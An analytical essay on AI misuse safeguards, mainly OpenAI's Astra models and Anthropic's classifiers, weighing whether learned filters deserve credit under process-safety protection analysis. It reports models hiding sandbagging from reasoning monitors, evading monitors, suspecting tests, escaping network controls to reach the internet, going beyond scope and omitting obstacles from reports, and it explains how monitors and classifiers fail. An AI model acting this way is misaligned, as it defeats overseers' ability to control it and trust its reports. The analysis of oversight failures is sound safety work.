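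Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards in place, as the framework required. OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and allowed the rest to continue.

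OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes those requirements in more detail. Programs that run model-written code must operate in stronger isolation, and a single break-in must not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly in response to the Hugging Face incident. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28.

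These internal controls also include classifiers that read the model's activations, check every token it produces, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. The model could therefore continue for about an hour even if everything works as planned. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

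OpenAI has since shortened the last step. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's new "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. It does not shorten the time people need to decide whether to give that command.

For release, OpenAI required its safeguards to robustly prevent malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards also had to detect and contain harmful actions the model took without authorization. OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that causes billions of dollars in damage.

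These requirements are the closest OpenAI came to publishing a Critical standard for misuse. They are more specific than its general promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, which applies to both High and Critical models. Formally, Critical models differ from High models only in also needing adequate safeguards during development. OpenAI published no maximum rate at which dangerous requests may get through and no minimum number of hours that finding a jailbreak should take.

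OpenAI announced the requirements for release and its conclusion that Astra met them in the same post. It had set some requirements before restarting the large training run, but those governed its own research environment. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set the standard for public misuse before or after seeing how well Astra's safeguards performed.

A strict reader could object that OpenAI continued some work on Astra for more than three weeks before publishing this standard. OpenAI could answer that the duty to halt applied only once it had found the model to be Critical, and that it had specified the safeguards by then. But in its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI suggests treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule this out, and from August 7 its position was that it could not rule this out for Astra. OpenAI could settle the question in its rewrite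 of the Preparedness Framework by stating which kinds of work must stop, and when. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also introducing safeguards earlier in development.

### The layers behind the release

OpenAI protects Astra against misuse with trained refusals, real-time classifiers, offline detection and account enforcement. It had greatly improved the classifiers for GPT-5.6, and for Astra it invested further in the refusals and made its safeguards better at recognizing misuse spread over several conversations.

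The best-known result, from OpenAI's own announcement, is Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore let through about a fifth as many of these attacks (8.5% against 41%). The system card gives 95% confidence intervals of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison still exaggerates the progress. OpenAI's attacking models had written the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so a low score for Sol was to be expected. The effect is even larger in biology. On prompts of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of severe requests and Astra 98.2%, yet Sol gave safe answers 94.3% of the time on OpenAI's other test of severe biology prompts. Sol's apparent safety therefore depends heavily on how OpenAI chose the prompts. As a useful precaution, OpenAI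 generated half of the prompts with an attacker that it had not used in training.

The two models were about equally safe on less adversarial cyber requests. Astra's average safety score was slightly lower than Sol's on ordinary chats (0.970 against 0.983) and slightly higher on the more realistic of two sets of agent tasks (0.997 against 0.985).

OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers, so the figures don't measure how well the classifiers work. The company reports that the reasoning model in the second tier of its misuse monitor performed about as well in offline tests as the one used for GPT-5.5. But the monitor now had to screen a much more capable model, so the same miss rate could let through help that is more dangerous.

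The published evidence that Astra resists misuse better than its predecessors therefore largely concerns the assistant's own refusals. Relying on those refusals can still be good design, because they leave fewer harmful answers for the classifiers to catch.

OpenAI tested the layers together when it searched for jailbreaks. Old cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working attacks on ExploitBench, but OpenAI found new ones that elicited help with exploits, and it then worked to block those jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

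### What the public version refuses

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes a public model that is limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws, and blocked from creating exploits. OpenAI writes in its system card that, for anyone outside its trusted access program, its monitors restrict large-scale automated searches for flaws and the linking of several exploits into one attack.

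OpenAI measured how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol completed security tasks under the standard safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, the configuration for vetted defenders.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

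When users ask openly, the stricter safeguards in Astra's standard configuration prevent about 97% of the exploit demonstrations that Daybreak Blue allows (1 − 2.4/92) and about 90% of the red-teaming work (1 − 7.4/76.9). OpenAI does not separate refusals by the model from blocks by a classifier, so these percentages reflect their combined effect. The tests also provide little evidence about users who disguise their requests.

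Daybreak Blue leaves some limits in place. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with Daybreak Blue completed all the work of finding, analyzing and patching flaws, but only 3.5% of the requests in a separate evaluation of advanced and arbitrary cyber tasks. A smaller group of testers received more access, and Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would have access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

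Trusted access replaces some classifier protection with checks on the user. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic began exempting vetted organizations from some classifiers. OpenAI runs separate programs for cybersecurity and biology that let approved users get dual-use help its monitors would otherwise block. It verifies the identities of individuals who apply for cyber access and requires them to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. It still monitors approved users and blocks the most dangerous help for everyone. A criminal who steals an approved account might still get far more help from Astra than a member of the public could, so OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model.

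According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that the public restrictions on Astra would prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI expects to reduce these interruptions over time and to open Daybreak to more people. Fortune described defensive cybersecurity sales as a revenue stream that OpenAI considers critical, which gives the company a commercial reason to widen access. As with Fable 5, the protection in place at release may change in the months that follow.

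Safeguards also protect only the settings where they are running. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face incident. Its later tests led it to believe that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. If so, the failure was the decision to run such a capable system without them. The evidence is limited because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the later tests.

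### Monitors for the model's own conduct

OpenAI gave Astra a separate monitoring system to catch unauthorized actions. The system reads the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and its actions, and it can pause or end a conversation.

The new monitor has some gaps. It runs alongside the model and does not hold each action for approval, so Astra may do harm before the monitor intervenes. It does not cover one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some other requests, it can send an alert but cannot connect the separate steps or pause the conversation automatically.

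A more serious weakness is that Astra can control its written reasoning better than earlier models could. In one test, OpenAI told models to underperform on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly 100% of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than 11% with Astra. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which could see the model's full activity, caught 2.1% of such cases on a set of coding tasks. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch this behavior if Astra attempted it.

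OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system (a "honeypot") and hide its intentions. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning missed some of the attacks, but one that also saw its actions caught them all. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it does so.

OpenAI reported this decline on launch day. It argued that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. When OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks with the same kind of decoy nearby, Sol attacked the decoy about 55% of the time and Astra never did. In a lower-stakes test, Astra still tried to get around a warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

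OpenAI therefore calls the model's good conduct the primary protection against unauthorized actions and treats the monitors as a second layer. This seems the right order, given how badly some of the monitors did. But tests of conduct will overstate Astra's safety if it behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. In a simulation of ordinary work at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test in 8.83% of runs, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

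### Cheaper models

On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and a still cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna. The Safety Advisory Group found enough evidence to recommend placing both below Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. GPT-6 Sol produced working exploits on 22.1% of the tasks in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, while Android Central reports a score of 42.4% for Astra. The capability tests largely determined how strong the filter had to be, so if they had underestimated the models, the safeguards would have been too weak.

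A month later, OpenAI released a model that did meet the Critical threshold. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Terra available to developers and to subscribers on several plans, with the protections it had built for Astra. Terra costs $1 per million input tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Terra.

The low price affects the safety argument even if the safeguards are as good as Astra's. It lets an attacker afford more attempts and spread them over more accounts. It also attracts more legitimate users, so reviewers may have more false flags to sort through. If a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000 and attempts are independent, an attacker who can afford 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who can afford 1,000 has about a 63% chance. A developer that reuses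 its safeguards on a cheaper model should therefore reconsider its estimate of how many attempts those safeguards will face.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned update to its most capable model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

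OpenAI's stated concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was what the model might do for an honest user, which a better misuse classifier would not have addressed. For Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and the first Astra, the developer had to decide whether its safeguards would stop malicious users from getting dangerous help. OpenAI already had monitors for the behavior that concerned it in GPT-6.1 Astra, and could have argued that they made the release acceptable. It held the model back instead, which fits its view that monitors cannot replace good conduct as models become more capable.

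By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October, although it met the same Critical threshold as the first Astra. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations. OpenAI was therefore willing to release a Critical model in the same 6.1 generation when it was satisfied with the model's conduct.

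OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after September 20, according to IT之家, because a model in training had got around its network controls and gained limited internet access. This too was a failure of containment and conduct, with no malicious user involved. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI resumed the training with the models cut off from the internet.

On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and is the first of OpenAI's public models that the company rates High in AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model behaved about as well as the first Astra on most conduct tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning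 in some tests.

The omitted obstacles are awkward for OpenAI, because it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly for communicating poorly about its work. GPT-6.2 may still communicate much better than the withheld model. But OpenAI's explanation for withholding GPT-6.1 didn't include a score that a successor had to reach, so outsiders can't tell how much better GPT-6.2 is, or how much worse it could have been and still been released.

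GPT-6.2 was also less resistant to jailbreaks in some tests, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses. thezvi credits the company for reporting the problem plainly and considers it partly fixed. He is more doubtful about the monitoring and expects that checks on the model's reasoning will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. Refusing a wider range of requests reduces the help given to people who ask openly, but it is less effective against the many jailbreaks that disguise requests the model would otherwise refuse.

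## Whether a learned filter should count toward a required protection level

People disagree about whether a developer can count a classifier toward a standard meant to prevent mass deaths when nobody can prove that it will judge the next request correctly. Few on either side deny that classifiers stop a great deal of misuse. OpenAI counted a classifier toward such a standard for GPT-6 Astra, a model that its own framework would otherwise have barred from release.

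### Enforcement and judgment

In a real-time guard, a classifier scores the exchange, and a few lines of ordinary code stop the text if the score is above a threshold. An engineer can read and test that code, and in principle prove that text scoring above the threshold never reaches the user. The score itself comes from a very large set of learned numbers, and nobody can prove that it is right, so a developer can only estimate how often the classifier flags the right text.

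The guarantee is still useful. With trained refusals, the same model decides whether to refuse and writes the answer, so a jailbreak that changes the decision also releases the answer. A separate guard scores the answer against a threshold that the attacker's text can't change, so the attacker needs a harmful answer that also gets a low score.

Even this guarantee fails if the code has a fault or isn't running. In the first large test of Anthropic's classifiers, a software fault let testers receive more text after a flag. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use switched off blocking on Anthropic's human feedback platforms for 11 months. Neither failure was a classification error. Engineers can look for such faults, for instance by sending a prompt that should always be blocked through every product each day, but they have no such test for harmful requests that nobody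 has thought of yet.

### The lack of proof

A test set can statistically bound a classifier's error rate, but only for requests like those in the set, and attackers look for requests unlike them. Critics can fairly say that the required protection level then depends on a part of the system whose worst-case error is unknown.

Defenders of crediting classifiers can answer that safety and security controls routinely get credit without proof. Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures include two-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve sensitive actions, though nobody has proved that two employees will never collude. *Introduction to Layer of Protection Analysis* (Summers, 2002) lists standard operating procedures and alarms with a defined operator response among the protections that a chemical plant can count. An operator's reading of an alarm is also a learned judgment, and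 operators get tired. Denying classifiers credit for lack of proof would therefore mean denying it to many of the protections that refineries rely on.

This answer seems right but incomplete, because classifiers differ from operators in two ways. First, Summers expects plants to use accepted failure-rate data for each device, system or human, and there is no comparable data for classifiers under attack. Second, an operator's mistake affects one plant, while a prompt that fools a classifier will probably fool every copy of it, and anyone who learns of the prompt can use it.

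### A test from the process industry

Engineers use layer of protection analysis, which Summers describes, to decide which safeguards a plant can count and how much credit to give each. For a given accident scenario, they estimate how often its cause will occur and multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed.

Suppose a plant's operators expect a pressure surge once in 10 years and will accept a rupture once in 10,000 years. They need protections that together fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 surges, such as one that fails 1 time in 10 and another that fails 1 time in 100. If the better one depends on the sensor whose failure caused the surge, they can't count it. With only the other protection counted, the expected rupture rate is once in 100 years, which is 100 times the accepted rate.

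Summers warns that teams often list safeguards that only partly address the danger and don't check whether those safeguards are independent of one another, so they assume more protection than the equipment can provide. To prevent this, a safeguard can count as an independent protection layer only if it is specific, independent, dependable and auditable, criteria that the Center for Chemical Process Safety set out in 1993. AI developers are not bound by these criteria, but they also present their safeguards as layers, so the criteria are a useful check on how much protection they can claim.

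The safeguard must be **specific**, meaning that it can detect and prevent a particular dangerous event or limit its consequences. Anthropic's biology classifiers meet this requirement fairly well, because the company built them around particular uses by particular attackers. But Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from a process-safety consultancy, points out that the same safeguard may qualify for one scenario and not for another. The safeguards that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, so they earned no credit against chemical ones.

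In cybersecurity, the dangerous event is harder to specify, because a classifier often can't tell an authorized test from a crime.

Primatech also expects a protection layer to respond in time. A guard that blocks an answer before the user sees it meets this requirement. An offline monitor may meet it if the attacker's project takes months, but not if the attacker needs only one answer.

**Independence** is the hardest criterion for a classifier to meet. Summers requires a layer to be independent of the other layers and, most importantly, of whatever started the event. Here an attacker starts the event by writing prompts, and the classifier reads those same prompts. A plant would have the same problem if a pressure surge could change the reading on the gauge meant to detect it. A classifier that reads the assistant's reply is somewhat more independent, although the attacker influences the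 reply too.

The layers also depend on one another, so four of them can amount to far fewer independent ones. Trained refusals, real-time guards and offline monitors all act on much the same text, and a developer may train several of them on examples written by related models. A kind of request missing from those examples could get past all of them. Account bans often depend on the classifiers' flags, so an attacker whose requests never trigger a flag may never be banned.

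Under Primatech's rule, a plant should count only one of the safeguards that share a common cause of failure, and can choose the one most likely to fail if it wants to be cautious. The US Department of Energy's *FAQs for DOE-STD-1195-2011* (2015) similarly allow a plant's ordinary control system to count as one layer, no matter how many safety loops are involved. Under a rule like this, a developer could count only one layer for all its defenses that read the conversation.

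Refusing to count learned filters toward a required protection level would probably give them too little credit. Developers can build layers that differ in design and input. For example, a probe uses the model's internal activity, a text classifier uses the words, and an identity check uses neither. Jin and Summers (2015), in *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis*, argue that treating partly dependent layers as fully independent can be too optimistic, while giving them no credit is too pessimistic. They model the shared causes of failure in a gas pipeline and calculate how much protection remains.

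A developer could do something similar by running every layer on the same attacks and counting how often they all fail together. Published evidence suggests that this overlap varies by subject. GPT-5.6's two cyber checks appear to have missed mostly the same exchanges, while the misses of its biology checks overlapped less. A developer should therefore measure the overlap for each subject before multiplying any miss rates.

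A protection layer must be dependable, meaning it reduces the risk by a known and specified amount. Developers publish classifiers' recall on fixed tests, but those results are little help in estimating how much a classifier reduces the risk from someone with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's forecast that such jailbreaks would be public on at most one day in every five to ten allows a rough estimate of that reduction.

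Suppose a classifier misses 0.3% of harmful requests on ordinary days and all of them on the one day in ten when a public jailbreak is available. A harmful request on a random day then gets through about 10.3% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.003), so the classifier reduces the risk by a factor of just under 10. Eliminating every miss on ordinary days would raise that factor only to 10, while halving the number of jailbreak days would raise it to about 19.

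According to Kenexis, a safety consultancy, a factor of 10 is also the largest risk reduction that a plant can claim for an ordinary control system under IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industry. On these assumptions, a classifier should get about as much credit as a control system not designed as a safety device. Even that may be too much, because the estimate covers a single request, and an attacker with weeks to spare can keep trying until the classifier fails.

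The design must be **auditable**, meaning that it allows regular checks that the protection works. Classifiers should do well on this, since replaying old attacks against them repeatedly is much easier than testing a blast wall. But the setting that turned off Anthropic's blocking also turned off the logging, so the company had to go back to the raw transcripts to find what it had missed.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent on the platforms during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but the audit depended on a learned filter. If Sonnet 5 missed a dangerous conversation, staff probably never saw it. Anthropic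 concluded that it was now more likely to have other, similar problems it did not know about.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety has since expanded its list to seven attributes, according to the glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). They include access security (preventing unauthorized changes to a safeguard) and management of change (reviewing and approving any change before making it). Both address the kind of mistake Anthropic made, in which one setting disabled a safeguard for thousands of people.

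The Department of Energy also requires any control system that counts as a protection layer to have a limiting condition of operation, a rule about what must be working for the plant to keep running. AI developers could easily copy this requirement. For example, the rule could be that a model returns an error whenever its classifier is down. The enforcement code can guarantee this regardless of how accurate the classifier is.

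### Who chooses the tests

Developers choose the tests, grade the results and decide what to publish. They can also change the threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, but says they don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but Anthropic made it when its models might have met the old threshold.

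Redaction makes the problem worse. Anthropic said the public version of its Opus 4 safeguards report leaves out proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. Only the second is clearly withheld for safety. Readers who find a gap in the argument can't tell which reason applies, or whether the missing material would weaken the case.

Full disclosure would still be dangerous, because a list of the requests that a classifier misses also shows people how to get past it. The sensible alternative is to let a trusted outsider read everything and report whether the public version is fair.

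Anthropic has done this for another kind of risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two of the company's reports on sabotage, the risk that a model will work against its developer. For the first, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for more non-public evidence. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. METR found the redactions justified on balance. For the second, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also had an unredacted version, and it described its review process in an appendix.

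These reviews don't assess how well the misuse classifiers work, but they weaken the claim that secrecy makes outside checks impossible. Anthropic's commitment to such reviews is weak. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) quotes the company's promise to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the August 2026 report but did not. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) thinks the Trust should at least request one next time.

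For that report, Anthropic instead gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and published the model's review of a draft. According to the review, one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and deserves credit for publishing them, but a review by the developer's own model is a poor substitute for one by outsiders.

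Developers already use outside testing of their safeguards as a partial remedy. The UK AI Security Institute found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's systems before release, and OpenAI published them. But OpenAI still decided whether its fixes were good enough.

### Pressure to block less

Customers may complain or switch to a competitor when a classifier blocks a harmless request, but usually nobody complains when it misses a harmful one. A team that adjusts its classifier in response to customer feedback will therefore tend to make it block less, even if nobody intends to weaken the protection.

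Developers can reduce this pressure by keeping the classifier's scope narrow. If it covers only a few subjects that most customers never raise, the developer can block requests on weak suspicion, and professionals who work on those subjects can apply for vetted access. This approach works better for biology than for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's record is mixed. It set a larger safety margin for Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers than for previous models, choosing to block more legitimate work. In August 2026 it greatly narrowed the same model's biology classifier. That change was an improvement if the classifier still catches as many dangerous requests. Developers that announce such a change should publish recall before and after it, since a fall in blocks alone could mean either greater accuracy or weaker protection.

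Vetted access also shifts some of the risk to the vetting. The Next Web describes a second incident on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biology classifiers set to block requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A developer that relies on vetting should test it as seriously as it tests the classifier, including by having red-teamers apply for access under false pretenses.

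### Attackers who improve

Outside researchers have published attacks that defeat the classifiers on deployed systems, and developers expect more. Developers usually reply that they can repair a classifier quickly, often within days. If they rely on that argument, much of the credit toward the protection level belongs to the people who notice and fix failures. A classifier that was adequate at launch may not remain so if the company moves those people to other work.

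Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways to make this capacity more credible. Developers could hold drills before release to check whether they can respond in the time they have promised. They should also avoid training the safeguards on red-teamers' requests, except through the same patching process they will use after release. Otherwise the safeguards may get better at stopping the red team without getting better at stopping anyone else.

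Repair offers little protection against a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret, or against an attack the developer cannot fix. If repair fails, Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer can restrict access to the model as a last resort. Restricting access works against any attack because it does not depend on recognizing harmful text. A company that counts fast repair as protection should therefore say when it would restrict access if repair failed, even though the restriction would cost it revenue.

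### Four positions on credit

**Full credit** means that the classifiers, together with the other layers, satisfy the standard without any further reduction in the model's abilities or limit on who can use it. Anthropic took this position when it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did when it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for a public launch. Full credit does not require infallible classifiers. In its report on activating the protections, Anthropic wrote that "no classifier is perfect" and called its real-time guards a first step.

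In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity program, Teran commended OpenAI for treating ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence of danger. Teran also praised OpenAI's outside testing and continuous monitoring, and recommended the approach to other developers.

The praise was mainly for OpenAI's process. Teran asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers, and how quickly it could detect and stop malicious users. Full credit depends on the answers, so the article supports the claim that OpenAI was doing more than other companies more strongly than the claim that it was doing enough.

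Clymer and colleagues would give safeguards partial credit, based on measurements of how much time they add to an attacker's work. In an easy case, experts might be able to judge without a formula that getting past the safeguards takes more time than the model's help saves. The developer would then have a good argument that a novice gains little from the model.

The credit applies only to attackers like those in the analysis. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, so a favorable result would not cover a criminal group with a larger budget. If a subject has too many routes to harm to test them all, they suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work, because a classifier that stops those will probably stop the others too. This could help in cybersecurity, but it doesn't address attacks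 that need only a few answers.

Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 come closest to the position that a classifier should count only alongside access limits. Anthropic expects to block high-risk dual-use cyber work, such as developing exploits, until it has better controls to limit access to "known good actors". In other words, it relies on the classifier to recognize the activity, but not to determine which users have a legitimate reason for it. OpenAI similarly gives approved defenders access to more of Astra's cyber abilities.

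This makes the classifier's task easier, since it no longer has to infer users' intentions. But the developer still depends on the classifier's learned judgment, because the public uses the same model. To avoid that dependence, the developer would have to limit the model to vetted users, which would exclude many harmless people.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a response to OpenAI's 2025 framework, thezvi rejects the idea that ordinary defense in depth is enough for High models, let alone Critical ones. He accepts that stronger safeguards would make misuse a lot harder, but argues that "no one knows how to make such defenses robust" and that they probably only buy time. He doubts that they can bring a High model's risk down to an acceptable level unless the model was already very close to the threshold.

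Anthropic made a similar concession when it introduced version 3 of its policy. It wrote that one company acting alone would probably find it difficult or impossible to make its models highly robust against misuse by states.

thezvi and Clymer and colleagues largely agree that safeguards cost attackers time. They differ on whether that is enough. Time is valuable if most attackers give up, or if defenders use it to fix the software that an attacker would target. It is worth much less against a patient group, or if the model stays available for years while jailbreaks accumulate. thezvi wrote before either company had released a model under these protections, and later tests showed that jailbreaks had become much harder to find. But the UK AI Security Institute kept finding them, which supports his doubt about robustness.

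The table applies each position to two releases.

| Position | Claude Opus 4 and novices seeking biological weapons | GPT-6 Astra and malicious hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | Release | Release |
| Partial credit by measured effort | Release if the measured delay keeps the added risk below a limit set in advance | Hard to justify, because a few good answers could cause severe harm |
| Credit only alongside access limits | Release, with exemptions only for vetted organizations | Release, with exploit development only for vetted defenders |
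| No credit at the highest levels | Some credit if the model was close to the threshold | Withhold the model or make it less capable |

The positions differ most on Astra because OpenAI had found that model to be Critical, whereas Anthropic never established that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold.

### When the weights are public

Holders of all four positions should agree that if anyone can download a model's weights, even a perfect classifier on the developer's servers gives no protection against people who run the model on their own computers. The developer also can't see those people's exchanges with the model, close their accounts or make them install a fix.

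Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes the premise that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Publishing the weights makes that premise false. A filter on the developer's hosted version might still stop people who lack the skill or equipment to run the model themselves. It deserves little credit for stopping anyone else, including people who rent the model from a company that runs no filter.

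If a thief publishes stolen model weights, other people can run the model without its classifier, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. The credit for a classifier therefore depends on how secure the weights are, and a developer can't make up for weak security by improving the classifier.

A developer that wants to publish the weights of a dangerous model needs a different argument. One, which Clymer and colleagues mention but do not analyze, is that an open model could improve society's defenses enough to offset the danger. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders could use it to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer would have to show that defenders could fix those flaws before attackers used the same model to exploit them.
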